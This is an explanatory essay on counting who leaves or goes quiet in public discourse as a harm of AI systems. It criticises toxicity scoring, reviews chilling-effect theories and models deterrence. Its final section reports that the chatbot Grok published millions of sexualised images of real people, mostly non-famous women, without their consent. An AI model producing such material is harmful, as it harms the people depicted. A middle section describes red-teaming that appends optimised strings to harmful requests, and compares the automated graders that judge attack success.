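# Measuring who is driven out of public discourse as an AI harm metric

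## What toxicity scores count and what they leave out

AI developers usually test their models for harm before release, and most of these tests score the model's output. An evaluator sends the model a set of prompts and counts how many responses are hateful, threatening or otherwise toxic. A different kind of test would count how many people leave public discussion, or say less in it, because of what others do with the model.

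A chatbot can help drive someone out of public discourse without scoring as more toxic. Two hypothetical chatbots, A and B, each give a toxic response to one prompt in a thousand, so a toxicity test rates them equally safe. People use both for homework and cover letters, but a few hundred people also use B to go after a local reporter. B writes them thousands of differently worded complaints to her editor, some calm posts that mention which school her children attend, and a long, polite, false story about how she got her job. Hardly any of it is rude. After three weeks, she deletes her account and asks for a transfer to the sports desk.

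*Exit*, which is what the reporter did, means leaving a platform, a profession or public office, or ceasing to post. *Self-censorship* is harder to spot because the person stays but withholds or softens what they would otherwise have said. A colleague of hers who keeps posting but drops the subject that set off the attack is censoring himself. *Deterred entry* means never taking part because of what one expects to suffer, as when a student sees all this and decides against journalism. A *targeted group* is a set of people, such as election officials, whom others attack because of a shared trait, role or opinion, whatever the group's politics.

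A count of toxic responses is an *output metric* because it measures what a model produces. An *outcome metric* measures what happens to people once a system is in use. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction between first-order effects, a system's immediate outputs, and second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of using it in the real world. The paper argues that benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions that dominate AI evaluation, can only answer questions about first-order effects.

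Oddly enough, the best-known output metric of all started out as an attempt to get at exit.

### How a toxicity score is made

Perspective API is a free web service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Since 2017, programs have sent it text and received scores between 0 and 1. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, put its peak traffic at 500 million requests a day.

For *The fabrics of machine moderation* (2021), Rieder and Skop interviewed people involved in the project and studied its public code and documentation. They trace the project to a meeting between Jigsaw's team and women targeted by Gamergate, a harassment campaign in the video game world. The team left convinced that abuse makes people "give up on conversations entirely". It also cited a Pew Research Center survey in which 27% of American internet users said they had decided against posting something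 after seeing someone else harassed. The project therefore set out to address both exit and self-censorship.

The product that came out of this works as follows:

1. Jigsaw gathers comments, including arguments between Wikipedia editors.
2. Paid online workers rate each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten of them read each one, without the conversation around it.
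3. Jigsaw merges their ratings into a single label.
4. A neural network learns which words and combinations of words go with which labels. For any new text it then returns a *toxicity score*, which is an estimate of how likely readers are to find the text toxic.
5. Whoever uses the score picks a threshold, often 0.5, and treats anything at or above it as toxic.

VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* explains that if seven out of ten raters call a comment toxic, a system might predict a 70% likelihood that someone will find it toxic. According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted on GitHub, a score of 0.8 means that eight out of ten people would find the comment toxic.

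A toxicity score can overstate the chance that a comment is toxic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised its scores against a collection in which half the comments were toxic, a much higher share than in a real comment section. Suppose a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of toxicity in that collection, or odds of 4 to 1. On a site where only one comment in twenty is toxic, the prior odds are 1 to 19 rather than 1 to 1, so the same score would give odds of 4 to 19, or a chance of about 17%. A threshold that works on one site can therefore be badly off on another, and Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often didn't report the threshold they used.

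*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a widely used test, has a language model continue each of a large set of sentence openings, or prompts, 25 times and scores every continuation with Perspective. It reports the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over the prompts, and the probability that at least one of the 25 reaches 0.5. All five models in the original study had a probability near or above one half, even on prompts that were not toxic themselves. This probability depends heavily on the number of tries. If each continuation had the same independent 2.7% chance of reaching 0.5, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − (1 − 0.027)^25, or about 50%. The measure is useful for assessing a model's worst outputs, but it doesn't show how often a reader would meet such text.

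Perspective cannot score an empty string, so *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a Google language model, gives an empty continuation a toxicity of 0.0 and notes that it could represent a chatbot refusing to respond. That score makes sense for a chatbot, but a person's silence would also score 0.0, even though it may be the harm in question.

### A guess about leaving

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as language that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Read literally, this definition calls for a prediction about whether someone will leave. Raters made that prediction by reading a comment and imagining how a reader would react, without seeing whether anyone left. They might be quite good at guessing which comments drive people away, but finding out how many people left requires counting them.

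Hartmann and colleagues point out that the public definition requires a comment to be rude and likely to drive people off, joining the two conditions with "that is", while the instructions to raters joined them with "or". A rater could therefore mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone, without guessing whether anyone would leave. The classifier learned from labels given for either reason without distinguishing them.

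Toxicity scores also depend on who is asked to imagine whether a comment would drive someone away. The target's exit matters most, and targets read comments differently from other people. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments drawn at random from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. People who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a comment as toxic, as were LGBTQ+ people and young adults, both groups with a history of being harassed. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) made a more controlled comparison at Google for *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, giving the same comments to three pools of American raters, one African American, one LGBTQ and one neither. The raters' identity made a statistically significant difference to how they rated comments about those groups. Averaging the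 ratings of ten crowd workers hides these differences.

Perspective scores one text at a time, and only its first 501 characters. The score doesn't account for who sent the text, who received it or what came before. The invented reporter left because of the combined effect of thousands of messages from hundreds of strangers, one of whom knew the school.

Hartmann and colleagues go further and call the behavioural premise contested. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on social media, and a study of Twitter in which toxic conversations had larger reply trees than civil ones. In their view, the same content repels some readers and engages others, so no score based on the text alone can capture its effect. This is a good argument against a single universal effect, but it is weaker as evidence about targets, because total time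 on a site can rise while the few people under attack leave.

Toxicity scores can still be useful as a warning sign. They can stand in for a measure of who is driven out if someone shows that they predict it. This has to be shown separately, and counting abuse cannot show it, because the count can fall simply because the targets have left.

### Whose speech scores as toxic

Errors in toxicity scores also fall unevenly, often on the people the scores were supposed to protect. Goyal and colleagues summarise two well-known findings about Perspective. It is more likely to give high toxicity scores to comments in African American English than to other comments, and it tends to rate harmless tweets by drag queens as more toxic than tweets by known white supremacists.

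Abusive comments mention some groups far more often than others, so a classifier that learns from words comes to treat those groups' names as signs of toxicity. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Jigsaw published this failure and tried to fix it. According to Rieder and Skop, the team listed 51 identity terms and added Wikipedia articles containing them to the training data as examples of non-toxic text. This worked for the terms on the list.

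The studies that Hartmann and colleagues collected also found that Perspective flagged slurs that a group had reclaimed, labelled replies *against* hate speech as hateful, and systematically missed hatred that depends on background knowledge. It scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97.

Toxicity scores can misrepresent harm because someone under attack who responds with profanity can receive a higher score than an attacker who uses a euphemism. A site that hides high-scoring comments may then hide the target's comment and leave the attacker's up, so the tool itself pushes people out of the conversation. Conversation AI, the research group behind Perspective, advised against using it for automated moderation because the models make too many errors. Error rates don't measure how many users have stopped commenting after a classifier wrongly flagged them.

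### A standard that moved, and is about to vanish

Hartmann and colleagues examined how far research had come to depend on Perspective and found 241 papers that use or study it. Eighteen were critiques. Of the rest, 83 tested Perspective itself, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 61 used it to evaluate language models, and 29 used it to filter training data by deleting flagged text before training.

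Using Perspective both to filter training data and to evaluate the finished model can hide its errors. If Perspective wrongly flags a dialect as toxic, the filter removes text in that dialect from the training data, and the model learns less of it. The evaluation doesn't detect the problem because it relies on the same faulty scores. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation.

The same text could also receive different scores at different times, because Jigsaw retrained the classifier from time to time. It did not publish a log of the changes or let users stay on an older version, and it told them that it could not announce every update. When researchers rescored the *RealToxicityPrompts* collection with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number of toxic prompts. Rescoring also changed the ranking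 of 37 language models on the toxicity test in HELM, a large public benchmark suite. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) advises researchers to record the date of every score and to rescore old outputs before comparing them with new ones.

Outsiders can measure gaps in toxicity scores between groups, but they cannot say what caused them because they have never learned who the raters were or exactly what text the raters saw. They will not be able to run new measurements after December 31, 2026, when Jigsaw shuts down its scoring service. Jigsaw announced the date in *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* and offered no direct help with migration. As a partial remedy, Hartmann and colleagues have released saved scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. They also checked the obvious replacements and found none that both keeps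 its versions fixed and states clearly what it measures.

Their paper openly argues for publicly governed tools, and it concedes that Perspective looks bad partly because Jigsaw published so much about it. Competitors that published nothing may be worse. Still, a toxicity measurement that can halve when the text hasn't changed is a poor guide to whether models are getting safer, let alone whether people are staying in public discourse.

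### Eight graders, one set of answers

A comparison of eight automated graders suggests that Perspective's problems are not unique to it. The comparison comes from red teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Researchers report the share of attempts that succeed, so a person or a program has to decide what counts as success. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) held the model outputs fixed and changed only the grader.

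They sent 520 harmful requests to two open models from Meta, Llama-2 and Llama-3, using two attack methods, which produced 2,080 responses. One of the attacks appends a computer-optimised string of characters to the request, and the first author labelled all 1,040 responses to that attack by hand. The table gives the percentage of those 1,040 responses that each grader classified as successful attacks. The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the human labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

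| Grader | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, yes/no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.71 |
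| GPT-4o, yes/no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 0.81 |

The eight graders' results range from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, rejecting 918 and accepting 10. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that the human labelled as harmful.

Two classifiers disagree about which model is more vulnerable. The HarmBench classifier rated Llama-2 as worse, although the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests, while OpenAI Moderation rated Llama-3 as clearly worse. The human labels show little difference. HarmBench missed 16 of the 26 harmful Llama-3 responses, 14 of which were answers to requests for misinformation such as fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the human labeler had not marked as harmful, and 32 of those were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.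 It flagged the refusals for the words they contained even though the model was declining to help, which is the same error as scoring "I am a gay man" as toxic.

Wan and colleagues also tried a classifier built to detect toxic language, but dropped it from the main comparison. It flagged 3 of the 1,040 responses and missed all 48 harmful ones, because harmful instructions rarely contain rude words. The complaints to the reporter's editor didn't contain rude words either.

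The study is small, with one annotator, English prompts and two old models, so the exact percentages will not carry over to current systems. The important finding is how much the graders differ. Even if all eight agreed, their scores would not measure the effect on the reporter, because they score only text and don't track what happens to people.

### Three layers of evaluation

The best-known call to look beyond outputs is *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that proposes evaluating AI systems at three layers. The *capability* layer covers tests of the system and its parts in isolation, including toxicity scoring. The *human interaction* layer covers the people who use the system or come into contact with its outputs. The *systemic impact* layer covers the system's effects on society, the economy and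 the natural environment.

For misinformation, a capability test can show that a model states falsehoods. Finding out whether anyone believes them takes a study of people, because belief depends on who is reading and how the product presents the falsehoods. Finding out whether the public comes to distrust the news takes a broader study, because that depends on institutions and norms. Each kind of evaluation adds context that the others lack, and evaluators can work on all three at the same time.

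The same three layers apply to harassment. At the capability layer, an evaluator asks whether the model will write the messages. At the interaction layer, the evaluator asks how easily a malicious user can get what they want and what the material does to the person it targets. At the systemic layer, the evaluator would ask whether fewer reporters now cover the subject. One person's exit from public debate therefore belongs to the interaction layer, while a wider drop in participation belongs to the systemic layer. Weidinger and colleagues note that some harms are too small to detect in individual interactions and only become visible across a whole system, which could easily be true of self-censorship.

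They also collected every safety evaluation they knew of up to October 2023. Most were at the capability layer, and few were at the other two. They called this shortage the "context gap". It exists partly because social systems are noisy and some effects cannot be known until a system is in use.

Many later papers have taken up the argument. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring systems after release as well as testing them beforehand, as with medicines, whose side effects in under-tested populations are nearly impossible to foresee. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a progression of evidence from benchmarks to long-running field studies at many sites. *CIRCLE* (2026) proposes a full procedure for testing systems in context. It says that evaluation still concentrates on the immediate outputs of models in isolated settings, a criticism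 that would also have applied in 2023.

Developers' published reports fit that diagnosis. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 sources from after release, most of them independent. They scored the detail of each on a scale from 0 to 3. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and independent evaluations 2.64. "Sensitive content", which includes hate speech, got the most consistent attention of any category. One interviewee said that companies worry about their reputations and so are "very focused on toxicity". Reuel and colleagues excluded effects on people and society from the start, so their results don't cover whether anyone was driven out of public discourse. The exclusion was defensible, since such effects depend on how people deploy a model and the study was about models before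 deployment.

Researchers who propose measuring outcomes usually mean outcomes for users. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) examined 28 deployments in education, healthcare, software engineering and law, and argue that evaluators should judge generative AI by "measurable improvements in human outcomes". They define a system's utility as the change in a person's capability from sustained interaction with it. That seems right for a tutoring program, but the reporter never interacted with chatbot B, so the calculation would omit her exit and include the capability gained by the people who drove her out.

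## How fear of attack could silence people

Counting the reporter's exit as a harm of chatbot B assumes that the attack drove her out. Several theories explain how an attack could do that. The best known is about libel suits and another is about failing companies, and none of the classic ones started with online abuse.

### Fear of a penalty

A *chilling effect* is a reduction in speech caused by fear of a penalty. *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) traces the term to a 1951 law review article by Paul Freund. The US Supreme Court then took up the idea in a series of free speech cases. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), it considered an Alabama libel law that required critics of public officials to guarantee the truth of every factual claim. Justice William Brennan wrote that under such a law, critics would hold back even true statements because they might not be able to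 prove them in court or afford to try.

Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, turned this worry into a general theory. A speaker who believes that what she wants to say is lawful still knows that courts make mistakes and that a defence costs money even when it succeeds. If she is rational, she weighs that risk before speaking, and sometimes she stays quiet. Schauer objected to this loss of lawful speech, but not to a law deterring unlawful speech.

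Youn (2013) uses a strict legal definition of a chilling effect, which requires government action that indirectly deters a speaker from exercising her First Amendment rights. Under that definition, the reporter didn't suffer a chilling effect, because the pressure came from strangers with a chatbot rather than the government. Other lawyers now use the term more broadly. Calvert (2025), in *Fear of Speaking Out Online*, lists job loss, ostracism and violence alongside legal sanctions as things that may chill speech. In *Fear and Free Speech* (2025), whose abstract appears on LexBlog, Helen Norton argues that people who fear for their physical safety at the hands of another speaker often speak less, or speak differently. The broader usage makes more sense for harassment, since a threat from a stranger can be at least as frightening as one from a prosecutor.

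### Fear of being in the minority

Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, a German pollster, proposed the *spiral of silence* in the 1970s. In her theory, people fear isolation, so they watch which opinions seem to be winning. Those who think their side is losing go quiet. Their side then looks smaller than it is, which leads more of them to go quiet.

Suppose 60 of the reporter's readers support her and 40 want her gone. All 40 opponents post but only 20 supporters do, so she appears to be losing by two to one. If half of those 20 then become too afraid to post, the ratio appears to be four to one. No reader has changed their mind or received a threat. A few hundred fake accounts could start the same process by making a common opinion look rare.

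Penney cites an experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff that fits this pattern. Stoycheff showed participants terms of agreement reminding them that someone could monitor what they did online. Those who believed their political opinions were outside the mainstream then held back from expressing them.

### Leaving or complaining

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes two main options people have when a company or an organisation gets worse. They can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave and so gives complaints more time to work. When leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality often go first, and the organisation loses its best critics.

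A social media user who reports abuse and demands better moderation is using voice. If she gives up and leaves, she also stops complaining, so complaints about abuse can fall while the abuse gets worse. The theory is less helpful for someone who stays and keeps quiet out of fear, like the reporter's colleague.

### Copying other people

Penney thinks Schauer's theory misdescribes how people decide. They seldom know the law well enough to calculate their legal risk, and a large body of experiments suggests that people often don't decide by calculating risk anyway. Penney also cites a review of deterrence research that described the effects of deterrence as "modest to negligible".

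Penney instead treats chilling as a kind of conformity. Someone who isn't sure what is safe to say looks at what other people are saying and does the same. Muzafer Sherif showed the basic tendency in a 1930s experiment in which he put people in a dark room and asked them how far a point of light had moved. The light was still, but an optical illusion made it seem to move. People gave varying answers when they were alone, but tended to agree on a distance when they answered aloud in groups of three. They kept to the group's answer when Sherif later tested them alone again.

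*We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* (Penney, 2025), the introduction to a book on chilling effects, lists four things that strengthen them: observation, uncertainty, personal threats, and the power and authority behind the threat. These add up, so a person who faces several should speak less than a person who faces one. Chen (2026), in *Book review*, says the book concludes that personal threats have the strongest effect. On this view, a vague law that applies to everyone has a fairly weak effect, while a stranger's threat against a named person has a strong one.

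The theory also covers people who keep talking but conform by saying blander things, perhaps without noticing. If the people around them are abusive, conforming can mean joining in, so a pile-on could draw in some bystanders as well as silencing others.

Much of the evidence here comes from situations very unlike harassment. The light in Sherif's experiment posed no threat to participants. Penney also relies on "watching eyes" studies, in which a picture of eyes makes people behave better, and acknowledges that some attempts to replicate them failed. The claim that personal threats chill speech most is plausible, but testing it properly requires studying people who have received such threats.

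### Four explanations for one quiet colleague

The theories disagree about what would bring the reporter's colleague back to the subject he dropped.

If the reporter is weighing risks, he should return to the subject once the risk falls, perhaps because the platform bans the attackers or his editor pays for security. Public support wouldn't matter unless it made him safer. If he has gone quiet because he feels outnumbered, many friendly letters should bring him back even while the attackers are still active. If he is conforming to other reporters, he should return to the subject after several of them do. In Hirschman's account, he may leave if another paper offers him a job, but otherwise he is more likely to stay and press his editor for help.

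More than one of these explanations could be true of the same man. Friendly letters, or seeing other reporters write safely, might also lower his estimate of the risk. To separate the explanations, a researcher would have to vary one factor while holding the rest fixed, which is easier in an experiment than in a newsroom.

### Guesses about what people would have said

Leslie Kendrick argues in *Speech, intent, and the chilling effect* (2013) that we can only guess whether a law chills speech, because nobody can observe whether people would have spoken more without it. Any remedy requires a further guess about how much speech it would restore.

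Kendrick was writing about legal rules that make punishment depend on the speaker's state of mind. For instance, American courts protect some false statements made in good faith so that people who aren't certain of their facts still dare to speak. Kendrick accepts that laws can chill speech and that courts should take that seriously, but objects that the evidence is too rough for a judge to use in choosing among several similar rules.

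*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) shows how hard it is to protect speech when the fear comes from a private person. A man had stalked a musician, who cancelled concerts and eventually gave up her singing career. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the state had not been required to show that he was at least reckless about whether his messages were threatening. The majority reasoned that a lower bar might deter other people from lawful speech. As Penney complains, the Court ignored the chilling effect on the musician.

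Penney has two replies to people who doubt that chilling effects are real. The first is that researchers have since found them in real behaviour, for instance in Penney's own study of Wikipedia readership after the 2013 leaks about government surveillance. The second is that sceptics look for the wrong thing. Eric Posner, a law professor, asked in 2013 whether Americans had become less politically active during twelve years of growing surveillance, and thought all the evidence pointed the other way. Penney answers that chilled people often keep talking, only more cautiously, so a busy public debate is weak evidence against chilling effects.

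The appeal to data is the better reply. The point about cautious speech may well be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because silence and noisy debate would both be consistent with chilling. It is useful only if a researcher says in advance what caution would look like, such as fewer posts on a particular subject, and then checks for it.

Measuring the effect of harassment should also take less guesswork than measuring the effect of a law. A national law applies to everyone at once, which leaves few unaffected people for comparison. An attack hits one person on a known date, so a researcher can compare her posts before and after it, and compare her with similar people who weren't attacked. The comparison is still imperfect because attackers choose their targets, often when those people are unusually visible.

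### A rule for deciding whether to speak

Deterrence is the easiest of these theories to put into numbers. A person speaks if

B > p × H + C

where B is the benefit of speaking, p is the chance that speaking brings on an attack, H is the harm an attack would do, and C is the cost of precautions, such as locking down accounts or taking a different route home. The units are arbitrary as long as B, H and C share them.

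Leaving out precautions for now, if the benefit is 10 and the harm is 500, she speaks only when the chance of an attack is below 10 ÷ 500, or 2%. At 1%, the expected harm is 5, which is less than the benefit. At 3%, the expected harm is 15, so she keeps quiet, even though nothing would happen 97 times out of 100.

Precautions can keep her talking. Suppose she can spend 4 on precautions that cut the chance of an attack from 3% back to 1%. Her expected loss from an attack is then 5, which with the precautions makes 9, so she still speaks. A count of people who left would show no harm, but she now gains only 1 from speaking, compared with 5 when the risk was 1% without precautions.

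She can also soften what she says. If a vaguer post is worth only 4 to her but has a 0.5% chance of bringing on an attack, its expected harm is 2.5 and she comes out 1.5 ahead. The frank post, with a 3% risk, would leave her 5 behind. This matters for the dispute between Schauer and Penney because someone who calmly weighed the risks would also speak blandly and cautiously, so such speech isn't proof of conformity.

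Leaving altogether makes sense when keeping quiet doesn't stop the abuse. A writer who is attacked only when she writes about one subject can drop that subject. But if attackers send her abuse every day whatever she writes, she might get relief only by closing her account.

People don't do this arithmetic, and Penney's criticism of deterrence also applies to the rule. But the criticism is weaker for harassment than for vague laws, because deterrence works best when a penalty is intense, quick and likely, and Penney grants that victims see targeted online abuse that way.

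### What generative AI may change

A chatbot could most obviously raise p, by reducing the work that an attack takes. Suppose ten harassers have 30 hours each, and 2,000 people write about a subject they hate. If attacking one writer takes 15 hours by hand, the harassers can attack 20 people, or 1% of the total. If a chatbot cuts the work to 5 hours, they can attack 60, or 3%. With the figures above, that increase is enough to make someone who would have spoken stay silent. This assumes that the harassers spend all the time they save on attacking more writers.

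More realistic material would mainly raise H. A convincing fake nude or a cloned voice may do more damage to someone's job and family life than a crude insult. If H rises from 500 to 1,500, a 1% chance of attack has an expected harm of 15, and she goes quiet even though attacks are no more common than before. Realistic fakes could also raise C, for example if she spends a weekend removing photos of herself from the internet.

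When attacks take less effort, attackers may target a wider range of people. Someone who has to do everything by hand has a reason to pick a well-known victim. Once an attack takes almost no effort, a parent who spoke up at one school meeting may be worth attacking too, which would raise p, her chance of being attacked, from practically zero.

All of this is conjecture, and some of the effects could be the opposite of those described. People may stop believing fakes as they get used to them, which would lower H. AI filters that hide abuse before the target reads it could also lower H, and let her take fewer precautions.

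### Why bystanders may go quiet too

An attack could take little effort even without generative AI. Penney describes how someone impersonated the novelist Stephanie Feldman on Twitter using only a photo and a login. The impostor portrayed her as a feminist who supported killing all white men, and also tried to get her fired. She received threats and hate mail daily for months and withdrew from the internet. She was afraid even to promote a book she had edited, in case the attackers targeted her or its contributors. Penney says the campaign also made her friends and colleagues more reluctant to speak.

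The decision rule gives one reason why fear of attack might silence people. A person decides using her own estimate of p, which she may base on what happens to others. If a writer has seen 100 posts like hers and one of them led to an attack, she may put the chance at 1%. If the next two posts both lead to attacks, her estimate rises to 3 in 102, or almost 3%. She is now past the tipping point, even though nobody has attacked her. She may also be overestimating the chance, because people remember attacks better than posts that passed without incident.

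Bystanders can also feel outnumbered. Each colleague who goes quiet leaves the others more exposed. A measure that tracked only the people under attack would miss these bystanders.

### How abuse can fall as people leave

Once people leave, they no longer show up in abuse statistics. Suppose 1,000 women each post 10 times a month and 10% of their posts draw one abusive reply, for a total of 1,000 abusive replies a month. The table compares this starting point with two possible outcomes.

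| | Women posting | Posts a month | Share of posts attacked | Abusive replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 400 leave and attacks become more frequent | 600 | 6,000 | 15% | 900 |
| The 200 most visible women leave | 800 | 8,000 | 2.5% | 200 |

When 400 of 1,000 women leave, the number of abusive replies falls by 10%. A platform could report this as progress, even though each remaining post is 50% more likely to draw abuse.

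The rate of abuse can also mislead, although reporting it instead of the count would catch the problem in that case. Suppose the original 10% was an average over two groups. Attackers replied abusively to 40% of the posts by 200 visible women (800 replies) and to 2.5% of the posts by the other 800 women (200 replies). If the visible women all leave, the rate drops from 10% to 2.5%, even though the women who stayed are no safer than before.

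This is *survivorship bias*, the error that comes from studying only the people who remain when those who left were different. A researcher can avoid it by keeping all 1,000 women in the calculation, including those who stop posting. The researcher would then see that 200 had left, and could ask how many would have left anyway.

### What evidence could test

Several of these ideas make predictions that could turn out to be wrong:

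- Silence should have tipping points. For someone whose limit is 2%, a rise in risk from 1% to 1.5% changes nothing and a rise to 3% changes everything. A study that covers only small changes in abuse may find no effect.
- Threats that mention a person's home or children should silence people more than the same number of general insults. If they don't, Penney is wrong about personal threats.
- After an attack, people who share the target's subject or background should cut back more than people who don't, even if nobody has attacked them.
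- If conformity is at work, the people who stay should start to sound more like those around them. In an abusive group, that would mean more abuse.

The *selection hypothesis* is harder to test. Under this hypothesis, people who enter public life are unusually resilient because those who would have found the abuse unbearable expected it and stayed out. Suppose 1,000 people are thinking of running for office, and each puts the benefit at 10 units and the chance of an attack at 3%. An attack would do 500 units of harm to half of them, and 100 to the other half, who are less easily hurt or can pay for security. The more vulnerable half expect 15 units of harm and don't run, while the other half expect 3 and do. For simplicity, suppose everyone who runs wins.

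If the chance of an attack doubles to 6%, the officeholders' expected loss rises to 6, which is still less than 10, so none of them quits. A study of officeholders would correctly find that doubling the risk had no effect on how many quit, but it would leave out the 500 people who never ran.

*Toll of Trolls*, by Jarman, raises this kind of selection as a possible reason why online hostility was not driving women out of US state legislatures. Officeholders would also stay if abuse had little effect on careers, so their staying doesn't show which explanation is right. If the selection hypothesis is right, people who considered running and decided against it should expect to suffer more from abuse than those who ran. A sudden rise in abuse would allow another test. People who took office before the rise expected less abuse, so they should quit more often than those who took office after it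 and knew how bad the abuse was.

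## Cases of AI-enabled harassment

*AI-enabled harassment* is abuse of a person that an AI system produced, altered, spread or initiated. Records of real cases are rarely as complete as the invented reporter's story, which includes the messages, the chatbot that wrote them and the day she closed her account. Journalists can usually find out what the system did and whom it hurt. They less often learn what the person did next, and hardly anyone collects counts of how victims respond.

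### Grok on X

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has been part of Musk's social network X since December 2024. Users can address Grok in a public thread, and it replies there. From late December 2025, people used it for *nudification*, which means using AI to make a false nude or sexualised image of a real person. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that this used to take four steps: getting a tool, finding a photo of the target, making the image in private and posting it. Grok reduced these to one, because the photo was often already on X and Grok published the result itself.

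Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images*, recorded events day by day. On December 24, Musk announced a feature that let people edit images with Grok, including images that other users had posted, without telling those users. Requests to undress women and girls rose sharply between December 28 and 31. Interest surged after Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini on December 31, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. Musk's first comment on the scandal, on January 2, was a laughing emoji. The next day he warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences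 as people who uploaded it.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, examined 20,000 images that Grok made between December 25 and January 1. An AI model recognised a public figure in only 6% of them, so most of the people shown were probably not famous. This fits the conjecture that attackers will target more obscure people once an attack takes almost no effort.

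Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, at least a quarter of which asked for an image. About 95% of the 50,000 were replies, nearly always to someone else's post. A woman could therefore lower her risk by posting fewer photos or none.

By January 9, X had limited image-making through Grok's public account to paying subscribers. Verified users accounted for 22% of the images before this change and virtually all of them afterwards, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). On January 14, X announced a wider block intended to stop the account from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the block covered all users, paying or not. These limits did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, as Conger and colleagues noted.

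### Four ways to count the images

Four estimates of the flood appeared in January, and they look inconsistent at first.

Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analysed 24 hours of posts by Grok's account on January 5 and 6 and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour (Bloomberg, *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour*, 2026). These made up 85% of all the images Grok posted, and the five other leading sites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 an hour (Nolan, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, 2026).

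The New York Times got its total of 4.4 million images from an analytics company. It ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and its journalists checked a selection by hand. At least 41% of the 525,000 were sexualised images of women, which would be about 1.8 million at the same rate across the full 4.4 million.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images and, with the help of AI, classified 12,995 (65%) as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group scaled this up to an estimate of 3,002,712 sexualised images out of about 4.6 million.

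AI Forensics made no estimate of a total. Bouchaud had a Google model describe each of the 20,000 images and checked 100 by hand.

| Who counted | Period | Images examined | What qualified | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | 24 hours, January 5–6 | Posts by Grok's account | Sexually suggestive or nudifying | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31–January 8 | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million |
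| CCDH | December 29–January 8 | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | About 3 million |
| Bouchaud | December 25–January 1 | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% of the sample |

Sampling error can't explain the gap of 1.2 million between the two totals. A random sample of 20,000 has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, or about 30,000 of 4.6 million images. The definitions matter far more. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire were women. If the same share held for CCDH's 3 million images, about 2.4 million would show women, and counting only those would close about half the gap. The rest could come from CCDH's broader definition of what is sexual, its slightly longer period and the newspaper's deliberate caution.

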